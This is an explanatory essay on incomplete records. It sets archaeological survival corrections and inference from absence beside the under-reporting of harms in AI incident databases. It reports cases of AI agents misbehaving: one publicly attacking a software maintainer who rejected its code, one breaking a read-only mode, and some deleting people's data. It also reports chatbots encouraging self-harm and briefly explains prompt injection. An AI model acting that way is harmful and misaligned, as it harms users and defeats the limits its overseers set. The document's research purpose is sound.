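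Contreras and Codding tested the global volcanic curve on simulated populations, whose true sizes they knew. They simulated a constant and a growing population, each in a stable and an active landscape with surfaces of various ages. A site could survive only on a surface at least as old as itself. They drew 1,000 radiocarbon dates from what survived, then tried to recover the original population with no correction, with the volcanic curve, and with a local correction based on the ages of the landforms. In all four cases the local correction came closer than no correction. The volcanic curve did as well as the local correction for a few stretches of time but worse for many more.

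They also ran a more realistic simulation based on the Coso Basin in California. Dunes, dry lake beds and fans of river sediment that formed within roughly the last 8,400 years cover about 42% of the basin's surface, so archaeologists can find older sites only on the remaining 58%. If people had camped evenly across the basin, an archaeologist would need to multiply the number of older sites found by about 1.7 (1/0.58), before allowing for any other loss.

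The simulated population was low in the middle of the last 11,700 years. All three methods detected this low period, but their results differed for the times before and after it.

| | Before the low | After the low |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | Moderate and stable | Fast growth to a high, stable level |
| No correction | Steady growth | Growth |
| Volcanic correction | A dramatic boom just before the low | Strong but short-lived growth |
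| Local correction | Generally high, with booms and busts | Fast growth to a high, stable level |

The volcanic correction added too little to the earliest part of the record and too much to the period just before the low. It also reduced the record for the last 4,000 years, which Contreras and Codding attribute to a mathematical side effect.

The test favoured the local correction, because Contreras and Codding calculated it from the same landform ages they had used to remove sites. In the field, an archaeologist would have to estimate those ages and would get some wrong. The simulation therefore shows how well a local correction can work when the geology is well known. In 2023, Contreras and Codding knew of no study that had tried to build such a correction for a real region.

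Even with the right landform ages, the local correction made a stable early population appear to boom and bust, because a multiplier enlarges chance variation along with everything else. Suppose a steady population leaves an average of one surviving date per century. By chance, some centuries will have none, some one and some two. Multiplied by 7.6, these become 0, 7.6 and 15.2, which looks like a population that kept collapsing and recovering.

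Archaeologists can avoid this problem by leaving the dates uncorrected and comparing them with the curve. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* compares the real dates with the pattern that a constant population would leave after normal losses, to find where they differ. Archaeologists can also run the analysis both with and without the correction, as Weitzel and Codding did in *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* to make sure that the correction had not produced their results.

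Palaeontologists have tested a similar correction against real evidence. In *Inferring skeletal production from time-averaged assemblages*, Tomašových, Kidwell and Barber (2015) estimated when animals produced the skeletal remains now found at different water depths, allowing for how quickly such remains disintegrate. The corrected estimates agreed well with the changes expected from a separate record of sea level. This is better evidence that correcting for loss can work than a simulation would be, though the team had measured the loss for the kind of remains it was studying.

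None of these methods deals with recovery. The number of dates from a region also depends on which periods interest archaeologists and who pays for the laboratory work. Wyoming, for example, stands out in the Canadian Archaeological Radiocarbon Database because regions report their dates differently. Researchers still use dates as data because they have few alternatives. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, which covers 10,000 years in the central Andes, acknowledges the approach "has been critiqued almost as widely as it has been used" but relies on it as the only population measure readily available at many scales.

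### Why the curve cannot bring back wood

The volcanic curve corrects for age but not for material. Bone lasts far better than wood, but even bone does not follow the curve. IFLScience's *Bones Disappear Faster Than Sediment* reports that bone disappears faster than the sediments on land, and that the gap is wider in the continental United States and South America than in the Arctic. The article is based on *Spatio-temporal variation in the preservation of ancient faunal remains* (2016), which concerns the use of radiocarbon dates to track animal populations. A curve based on sediment would raise the counts of older bones too little for that purpose.

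The same uncertainty affects the debate over why mammoths and other large animals died out in North America. If hunters were responsible, the animals should have started to decline when people of the Clovis culture arrived. Because more of the older bones have been lost, the number of dated fossils tends to rise towards the present. A fall in the number is therefore probably real, and Pelton and colleagues proposed looking for when it begins. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) replied that the apparent start depends on the assumed rate of loss, since heavy loss of older bones can hide the start of a decline. Many of the dates are uncertain by centuries, and the Clovis period lasted only a few centuries, so they doubt that anyone could show convincingly that the decline began when Clovis people arrived.

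The volcanic correction does not change the ratio of stone to wooden tools of the same age. If the 500 stone tools and one wooden tool in the invented record were all 10,000 years old, the correction would multiply both numbers by 7.6, giving 3,800 stone tools and 7.6 wooden ones, which is still 500 to one. To correct the ratio, an archaeologist would need a separate survival rate for wood in that kind of ground. Similarly, a single multiplier for AI incidents would not change the ratio of well-reported to badly reported harms.

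If no wooden tools survive, archaeologists can't use even a correct survival rate for wood to estimate how many there were, because any multiple of zero is zero. Contreras and Codding met this problem in the earliest part of the Coso Basin simulation, where neither correction recovered the full population. Archaeologists could fill such a gap with an estimate, but they would have to assume that people were there and that their traces had vanished. Contreras and Codding think most of their colleagues would consider that assumption excessive.

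### The chance of finding nothing

Although a zero cannot be multiplied up, it can still set a limit on how much there was. Let s be the chance that any one object survives and an archaeologist finds it, and let n be the number of objects that people made. The chance of missing one object is 1 − s. If each object's fate is independent of the others, the chance of missing all of them is:

(1 − s)^n

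If people made 1,000 wooden tools, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being found, the chance of finding none is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. If they made only ten stone tools, each with a 50% chance of being found, the chance of finding none is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Finding no stone tools would therefore be strong evidence that these people made fewer than ten, but archaeologists should expect to find no wooden tools even if people made 1,000.

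The formula also gives an upper limit on the number of wooden tools made. With the same 1-in-10,000 chance, people would have to make about 30,000 before the probability of finding none dropped to 5%. An archaeologist who finds no wood can be fairly confident that there were fewer than 30,000 tools, but that limit is too high to reveal much about a small group.

In practice, the wooden objects at one site tend to survive or rot together, which makes an absence even harder to interpret. Suppose the 1,000 wooden tools were divided evenly among ten camps, and each camp had a 1 in 10,000 chance that all its tools survived and excavators found them. Otherwise, they would find none from that camp. Each tool has the same chance of being found as before, but the probability of finding none at all rises from 90% to 99.9%, because there are now only ten chances of a find instead of a thousand.

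In *Inference from absence*, Wallach (2019) argues that archaeologists are nevertheless right to draw conclusions from missing evidence more often than other scientists do, because people leave a great deal behind and much of it is durable. He cites an estimate that stone-tool users each made between 10 and 100 tools a year. At the lower rate, a band of 25 people would make 250 a year. Even if an archaeologist had only a 1-in-50 chance of finding each one, the probability of missing all 250 would be about 0.6%.

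One of his examples is the excavation of Et-Tell, a mound that archaeologists generally identified with the biblical city of Ai. In the early 1930s Marquet-Krause reported that the site had remains from before and after the Middle and Late Bronze Ages but practically none from those periods. Many scholars concluded that the conquest of Ai described in Joshua had not happened. A larger excavation thirty years later confirmed the gap. A few pieces of pottery might have belonged to the missing periods, but archaeologists treated them as strays because objects can move between layers.

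Wallach puts the strength of such an argument into a formula. It compares how likely excavators are to find nothing if a site was empty in some period with how likely they are to find nothing if people lived there:

R = (1 − αq) / (1 − αp)

Here α is the chance that the searchers find a trace if there is one, p is the chance that an occupied site contains a trace, and q is the chance that an unoccupied site contains a stray one. For durable remains at a settlement, p is close to 1. Wallach takes q to be 0.1. In a careful excavation, with α at 0.8, R is 4.6, so finding nothing is 4.6 times as likely at an unoccupied site as at an occupied one. When archaeologists only walk across the surface, α may be as low as 0.2, and R falls to about 1.2.

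He warns that the argument often fails for organic materials, because nobody can assume that they left a lasting trace. By the formula, if an occupied site has only a 1% chance of containing surviving wood, and there are no strays, R is 1.008 even in a careful excavation. Weak evidence from many independent sites can add up. Twenty surface surveys with an R of 1.2 each would give a combined R of 1.2^20, or about 38, but twenty careful excavations that found no wood would give only about 1.2.

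One of the better-known arguments from absence relies on a large number of sites. Roebroeks and Villa concluded that people in Europe did not use fire habitually until 300,000 to 400,000 years ago, because many earlier cave sites contain no convincing evidence of it. Wallach also stresses that a thorough search of one place provides little evidence about places nobody has searched. For years archaeologists supported a late date for the arrival of the first people in the Americas by pointing to the lack of earlier finds at many sites, until discoveries elsewhere cast serious doubt on that date.

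### Which questions to ask

In *Archaeology after the loss of innocence*, Perreault (2023) argues that archaeologists should respond to a damaged record by changing their questions. He thinks they too often accept an interpretation because it is consistent with the finds. When most of the evidence is gone, several incompatible interpretations may be consistent with what remains. He wants archaeologists to look for a "smoking gun", evidence that favours one theory over its plausible rivals so clearly that any reasonable person would agree. A statistical pattern in thousands of measurements could count as one.

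He expects archaeologists will never find such evidence for most explanations of what particular people or groups did, because these concern events within a lifetime and the record usually merges much longer periods. They can better answer questions such as when people first domesticated pigs and how quickly the practice spread. He also recommends what he calls macroarchaeology, the study of patterns that emerge only across thousands of years and thousands of kilometres. By his standard, the logs from Kalambo Falls are good evidence of early woodworking, but finds from the waterlogged sites do not settle whether most early tools were wooden, because they are consistent with either answer.

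Loss causes problems for macroarchaeology too. Perreault lists among its successes the discovery that population booms and busts, rather than steady growth, followed the arrival of farming in Europe. Archaeologists have studied those changes by adding up radiocarbon dates, but in the Coso Basin simulation this method produced booms and busts from a population that had none. These false patterns appeared where dates were sparse, so confidence in the European finding should depend on how many dates support it. Working on a larger scale helps by adding dates, but Contreras and Codding point out that it also adds landscapes with different histories.

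In response to Perreault, some archaeologists argue that hard questions drive people to invent new methods. He replies that new methods often come from other disciplines, and that people who spend years on an unanswerable question tend to settle for an answer that merely fits the evidence. He compares this to a court that sends people to prison in the hope that proper evidence will turn up later.

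The philosopher Adrian Currie is more hopeful about what researchers can learn from poor evidence. He accepts that traces of the past become fewer and harder to read over time, but an event whose traces were widely scattered may still be recoverable. For example, researchers can identify woodworking from the wear on stone tools. In *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences* (2019), Currie also discusses evidence other than traces. Turner's *Speculation in the Historical Sciences* summarises Currie's case that researchers succeed by using whatever methods they can find, building on earlier results, and speculating in ways that have some basis in evidence. Turner largely agrees about the methods and the earlier results but questions the claim about speculation.

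The bamboo hypothesis is speculation of this kind, and it gave Xhauflair and colleagues a reason to study the wear that bamboo leaves on stone. Perreault does not object to pursuing an unlikely question, as long as everyone treats it as unanswered until decisive evidence appears. On his view, the wear research is worth doing, but nobody should yet use lost bamboo tools to explain why handaxes are scarce in East Asia.

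## The case that AI incident databases miss most failures

The people who run AI incident databases agree that the databases record only a fraction of the harm AI systems cause. American law requires airlines to report accidents to a regulator, but no such rule covered AI when the AI Incident Database (AIID) began. The AIID therefore relied on failures with "sufficient notoriety to be covered in either the popular or the research press", which is why it is described as representing only "public incidents". Atherton, its lead editor, considers even all the world's news coverage "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms" (Booth 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). People disagree about which failures are missing and how much the recorded ones can show.

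### How the databases find and admit entries

Most of the AIID's contents come from people who read a news article and submitted it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions. Named contributors, 123 in all, sent 4,932 of them, and anonymous contributors sent the rest. Some contributors also set up keyword alerts or search foreign news with translation software.

An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. The October 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor sets five conditions:

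- There was a specific event, not just a general risk or trend.
- An AI system played a part, even if nobody knows which one.
- Without that system, the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way.
- Somebody or something suffered more than ordinary inconvenience, or narrowly escaped it.
- At least one source supports the essential facts.

A narrow escape counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevents the harm. A robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker has to cut the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Cases invented by a chatbot count if a lawyer files them in a brief, but not if the lawyer notices them in a private draft. The rules also exclude most errors in laboratory tests, demonstrations of security flaws and ordinary service outages. Many failures are therefore missing because the editors never meant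 to collect them.

Some of this material goes into a separate category called issues, for risks that have not yet led to a recorded harm. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) write that a backlog of such reports had built up within two years of the database's launch. They describe its definition of an incident as "eventy" because a risk must become an event to qualify.

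Each entry covers one event, so a later lawsuit or recall over a crash does not become a second incident. The database had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, about five per incident, when Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed it in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of contributors, so it does not depend on what volunteers happen to read. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its data come from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. However, the software merges reports less reliably than a human editor. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage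 it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

A third catalogue, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also accepts public submissions, which editors review, as the AIID does. It records less about timing than the AIID. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) lists only a year for each AIAAIC entry, while the AIID has fields for beginning and ending dates.

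| | Where reports come from | Who admits them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1,618 (July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Automated news feed | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Human editors | Hundreds of incidents (2025) |

### From a harm to an entry

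Mengesha and colleagues contrast two imagined failures. In one, an American chatbot gives a shocking reply that spreads on social media, and the company issues a statement. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country lowers the scores of people who live in certain postcodes. The credit model may do far more damage, but it can drop out of the record at any stage.

Somebody has to recognise a harm as an AI failure before it can be reported. Anyone who sees a screenshot of a chatbot's reply knows that a machine wrote it, but a person who is refused a loan sees only the refusal, and lenders refuse people every day for ordinary reasons. Someone would have to compare many applicants from different postcodes to see the pattern.

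The evidence then has to become public. The chatbot's user has already posted it, but the lender holds the records that would reveal the pattern and has commercial and legal reasons to keep them private.

After that, somebody has to report the failure, and a contributor has to notice the report. A journalist can write about a viral screenshot in an afternoon. Showing that a lender penalises certain postcodes could take months, and the article might appear in a language that few contributors read. Richards and colleagues believe that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news reach the AIID, and that almost all of those that do come from English-language reports.

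Finally, the editors have to accept the report. Under the AIID's guide, a consequential decision against an identifiable group can be an incident, so an investigation that named the lender and traced the refusals would probably qualify. Editors would treat a study that found only a statistical gap between postcodes as an issue rather than an incident until someone identified the events behind the gap. They might also reject the chatbot's reply, because they look for a consequence beyond the offensive answer itself, such as psychological injury.

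A database can miss most harms even if no single filter removes many of them. If 80% of harms passed each of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues list, only about 26% would reach the database (0.8^6). At 50% per filter, about 1.6% would. Nobody has measured the real rates, but a database misses more than half of all harms if fewer than about 89% pass each filter.

### Which harms are over-recorded and under-recorded

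A kind of harm is over-recorded if it makes up a larger share of the database than of all the harms that occurred, even if most cases of it are missing. Mengesha and colleagues identify several features that make a harm more or less likely to be recorded.

| | More likely to enter | Less likely to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sudden and dramatic | Slow or chronic |
| Novelty | New or surprising | Subtle or routine |
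| Victim | An identifiable person with the means to complain | Many people, each harmed a little, and no complainant |
| Place | English-speaking countries | Remote places and countries that use other languages |
| Role of AI | Obvious | Hard to establish |
| Oversight | A regulator investigates | No institution keeps a record |

Victims of a biased algorithm may sue the company, which creates a public record, but only if they can connect the decision to the software. Governments may suppress reports of incidents related to terrorism.

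The AIID's current contents fit this pattern, though they do not prove it. MIT researchers publish a language model's classification of the entries, in which around half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Booth writes that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake videos (realistic fakes of real people) have outnumbered those linked to self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Deepfakes may really have become that common, but they are also unusually easy to document, because the victim is usually recognisable and anyone can copy the video as evidence. A refused loan leaves no such public evidence. The number of entries alone is not enough to tell how much of the increase comes from each cause.

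Harm in private conversations is much harder to see. Mengesha and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in 4 million conversations with American users in 2025. They found 12 matching entries in the AIID for that year.

News outlets' interest in particular topics also rises and falls. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage, while others decline or come and go. The collectors' interests also affect which incidents a database contains. Richards and colleagues found seven AIID incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspect sampling bias in this part of the database because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports.

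The AIID's editors try to compensate. Their guide warns that they may over-represent English-language and highly publicised cases, and advises them to search local outlets and use non-English terms where feasible. These searches add cases that would otherwise be missing, but only from the places searched, as happened with Kosovo.

### Entries that are hard to count

Recorded entries vary enormously in how much harm each one represents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) discusses a Dutch scandal in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. Many of their children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The AIID has one entry for all of this, although an editor could reasonably treat each family's case as a separate incident. It is also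 unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions or when the harm ended.

Generative AI makes this problem worse, because one system can repeat the same harm thousands of times. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in late December 2025. If each image were an incident, one hour's output would be more than four times the AIID's collection as of July 2026. The guide sensibly tells editors not to create an entry for every image in a campaign, but this makes the number of entries a poor measure of the number of victims.

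Some harms may have no individual victim. Paeth and colleagues give the example of an entry about YouTube, whose recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on society could still be serious. In 2024 they wrote that the AIID includes such cases. The 2026 guide appears stricter, since it tells editors to treat a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. Such a change can reduce the number of societal harms recorded even if no fewer occur.

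Other facts can never be recovered, for example because a company never logged what its system did or because someone destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues also point out that blaming an AI system requires a judgement about what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. They conclude that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps.

Because of these problems, Richards and colleagues compare similar entries with one another and make no claims about AI incidents in general. They also decided against using the number of articles attached to an entry to measure public interest. One prolific contributor had told them that the search for more articles ended when new ones stopped adding information, or when time ran out.

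### The same world with a different collector

A project that searched social media instead of newspapers produced a very different record. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. Their method had four steps:

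1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from X, formerly Twitter, that mentioned AI along with misbehaviour or shock. Each post had to contain an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5.
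4. The team merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

The AIID had only a small fraction of these incidents. In five months, a search of one website for one family of failures found nearly half as many incidents as the 1,460 that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the whole AIID. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute the gap to newspapers having little interest in technical failures that cause no deaths.

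That is probably only part of the explanation, because the two collections also have different rules for what they include. In one of the 698 incidents, a coding tool wrote a file to disk while running in a read-only mode. The AIID's editors would probably reject this case unless the file caused harm. The gap is therefore good evidence that the AIID contains little about this kind of behaviour, but weaker evidence that its editors overlooked hundreds of cases they would have accepted.

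The total also depends heavily on the threshold the team chose. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. The scores seem reasonably consistent with human judgement. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's agreement with the consensus of two experts was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the experts themselves. But the test was small, and agreement about a screenshot does not establish that the screenshot is genuine.

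Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their record has its own biases. Many X users work in technology, so the record probably over-represents coding tools and under-represents AI in hospitals and schools. Professional developers may be unable to post what they see at work, and other users may not realise that what they have seen is unusual. Adding this collection to the AIID would fill some gaps, but the combined record would still miss the postcode model, because its victims have no strange conversation to post.

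### What a partial record can still prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen outside a laboratory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call such cases "real-world proofs of existence". Their highest-scoring incident began when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular software library. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh wrote an account of the episode, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which were not designed to produce such behaviour. This case shows that such a failure can happen, however many similar ones went unrecorded, just as the logs from Kalambo Falls show that people could join timber even though nearly all the wood of that age has rotted.

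The argument works only for cases that somebody has checked, so an AIID entry is not enough by itself. Even a genuine case can prove less than it seems to. Several agents in the social media collection deleted databases or files, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that these agents may have misunderstood their instructions. Those cases prove that agents can destroy people's data, but not that they schemed to do so. None shows how often such failures happen.

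Supporters of the databases also hope that developers will learn from the causes of past failures, as airlines have done. This has worked in at least one case. Richards and colleagues describe a study of the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, including problems in the organisation as well as the technology, but it could draw on detailed reports by official investigators, which do not exist for most incidents.

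Without such investigations, the public evidence often lacks what an engineer would need to understand a failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. To understand why the attack worked, an investigator might need the agent's activity logs and the reasoning text it produced before acting. Databases that depend on voluntary, public information usually have neither. Among 163 reports that AIID editors had tagged as responses to incidents, Richards and colleagues found only five official statements that developers or deployers had volunteered, and in these the companies said almost nothing about what they would do differently.

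Richards and colleagues still think the entries are worth studying for what people did after an incident. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for instance, the reports covered the reactions of parents, the school, the police and politicians. News articles are much better evidence of public reactions than of what went wrong inside the software.

The last defence is that a database gives a minimum number of incidents. If it contains 50 real and separate cases of some harm, at least 50 happened. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most harms. The 77 OECD entries that shrank to three individual cases suggest more caution, at least until someone has checked the database for duplicates.

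A minimum can also be too low to help. Twelve entries are almost no use for judging whether the number of harmful chatbot conversations was closer to a thousand or to 4 million, and Mengesha and colleagues concede that recorded minimums currently have little effect on their estimates. A minimum is more useful when a decision depends on reaching a fixed number. A regulator who would recall a car after ten deaths from the same fault needs only ten verified cases, however many others went unrecorded.

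## Whether incident counts can show rates and trends

To judge whether an AI system is becoming safer, a regulator needs a rate, meaning the number of harms for a given amount of use, and has to know how that rate changes over time. An incident database supplies only a count. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a count combines three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × chance of being recorded

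Suppose a database lists 20 incidents involving some system in one year and 40 in the next. The table gives three invented scenarios for the second year, each of which would result in 40 listed incidents.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share recorded | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Second year, if use grew | 400 million | 5 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
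| Second year, if press attention grew | 100 million | 5 | 500 | 8% | 40 |
| Second year, if the system became more dangerous | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

If use grows fourfold while each use becomes half as dangerous, recorded incidents double. They also double if press attention grows fourfold instead while the number of harms halves. Someone who sees only the rise from 20 to 40 can't tell either of these from a system that has become twice as dangerous. Whether the rate or the total matters more depends on the decision. A person choosing whether to use the system should care about harm per use, but a health service treating the victims needs the total.

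### Comparing harm with exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these quantities, based on methods from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Epidemiologists also have incomplete records of cases and often don't know how many people were exposed. The method has four steps:

1. Write a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count as harm, and over what period.
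2. Estimate the harm and the exposure in two periods, usually successive years. Official records are the best evidence. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range.
3. Compare how fast harm and exposure grew. If harm grew faster, harm per exposure has risen.
4. Put the result into one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
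| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish both trends, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues reach this result for three of their five questions, including one about AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at such companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, so there is no exposure figure either.

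Besides setting a minimum for harm, incident databases mainly help the analyst to decide what to count.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns the number of conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them.

A language model searched the AIID and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both entries for 2024 are about individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six are about individuals, three are about safety tests that drew harmful replies from chatbots, and three describe general patterns. The model estimated that the entries represented two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, with almost all of the increase coming from two of the general entries. The OECD monitor's eight matches for 2024 reduced to one individual case, and its 77 entries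 for 2025 reduced to three.

With so few usable cases, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the harm from other sources:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. Mengesha and colleagues took 18% of them to be American and allowed for ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. This gave 34 million American users of all chatbots per week at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
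2. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave undesirable replies in difficult conversations of this kind. From its results, Mengesha and colleagues took the undesirable share to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
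4. Multiplying the monthly conversations by these shares gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | About 0.55 times |

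Harm per exposure therefore fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level, although total harm grew. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer is about right.) The category is "mitigating" because exposure rose and harm per exposure fell.

Mengesha and colleagues give that category a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". They get these weights by drawing many random values around each estimate, assuming that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. On the same assumptions, the chance that the rate fell works out at about 82%. The 58.6% is lower because the method is designed to reduce the weight when a fair number of the draws point the other way.

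The finding that chatbots became safer depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the relevant conversations by the undesirable share, so dividing harm by exposure gives that same share, averaged over the year. The user numbers affect only how much each month counts towards the average. The calculation also applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot, and Google had published no comparable figure by May 2026. The tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones, though an error of the same proportion in both years would not change the trend.

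Annual totals also hide changes within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, 145,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. Harm was higher in 2025 as a whole, but by December it had fallen to about its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

### When a constant bias cancels out

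Mengesha and colleagues' argument that a constant bias distorts trends less than totals rests on simple arithmetic. If a database records 1% of harms in both years, its entries grow exactly as fast as the harms do. But this requires the recorded share to stay the same:

growth in entries = growth in harms × growth in the share recorded

The self-harm case suggests that this share can change quickly. AIID entries grew sixfold while estimated harm grew 1.7 times, so if the estimate is right, the recorded share grew about 3.6 times. The share grew 1.8 times if only entries about individuals are counted. Press attention is a likely reason, since several suicides and the resulting lawsuits made headlines during this period. These figures are very rough, because one more entry in 2024 would have reduced the sixfold growth to fourfold. The entries about individuals also concern suicide and self-harm,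 which may not have grown at the same pace as harmful conversations.

The recorded share may have moved in the opposite direction for AI failures in general. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares growth in incidents with growth in use. Trout works for an AI insurance company. The paper's incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about matters such as banned accounts. Its use index combines numbers of users, messages, the amount of text processed and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew to 3.8 times their starting level and use grew to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by just over 80%.

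Trout and colleagues expect public interest in AI to inflate the number of AIID entries, and routine use to deflate it, because journalists lose interest in familiar failures. They suspect the second effect is much stronger, but they haven't measured either. If they are right, part of the 80% fall comes from a drop in reporting. But harm per use would have stayed level only if the chance of a harm being recorded had fallen by about 80% in just two years.

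They checked their result by leaving out one or two of the data series at a time, and the ratio of incidents to use fell in 44 of 45 versions. This guards against a single bad series but can't reveal a bias that all of them share. The size of the fall depends heavily on what they compare. AIID entries roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so that ratio fell 91% in two years. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1 times in a single year while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8 times, so that ratio fell only 12.5%. Moderation figures are also an odd measure of harm, because they rise when a company looks harder for violations and they include harms that the company prevented.

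A single correction for press attention would therefore suit AI incidents as poorly as the volcanic curve suits wood. Researchers would have to measure the change in reporting separately for each kind of harm. Driverless cars would be a good place to start, since US companies have to report their crashes to the government. The share of those crashes that also appear in a news-based database each year would show how the chance of the database recording a crash has changed.

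### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and epidemiologists apply it to lists of patients:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

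Suppose one database lists 100 cases of some harm, another lists 80, and 20 cases appear in both. The second database contains a fifth of the cases in the first. If it also contains a fifth of all cases, its 80 entries imply a total of 400. The two databases together list 160 different cases, so 240 would be in neither.

This works only if being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers don't meet this condition. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and newspapers report 100 of them. Each database picks up 60 of the 100 at random, so about 36 appear in both. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36, or 100, which is the number of cases the newspapers reported. The overlap contains no information about the other 900, because they could never have appeared in either database.

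Mengesha and colleagues cite an epidemiological paper on capture-recapture but do not use the method. Applying it to the AIID and the OECD monitor, which probably share many sources, would give a rough estimate of how many harms had reached the news. Researchers could then at least estimate how many of those harms the databases miss.

Missed matches cause the opposite error and make the estimate too high. If researchers recognised only ten of the 20 shared cases in the first example, because the two databases described the same events differently, the estimate would double to 800. A second list from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or hospital records, would only partly solve the problem of shared newspapers. The worst cases are more likely than others to reach both a hospital and a newspaper, so the estimate would probably still be too low.

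### Measuring what people fail to report

Surveys can find people who never reported a harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the US Federal Trade Commission that used surveys from 2005 to 2017. In that research, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud, or roughly one in 20, had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies.

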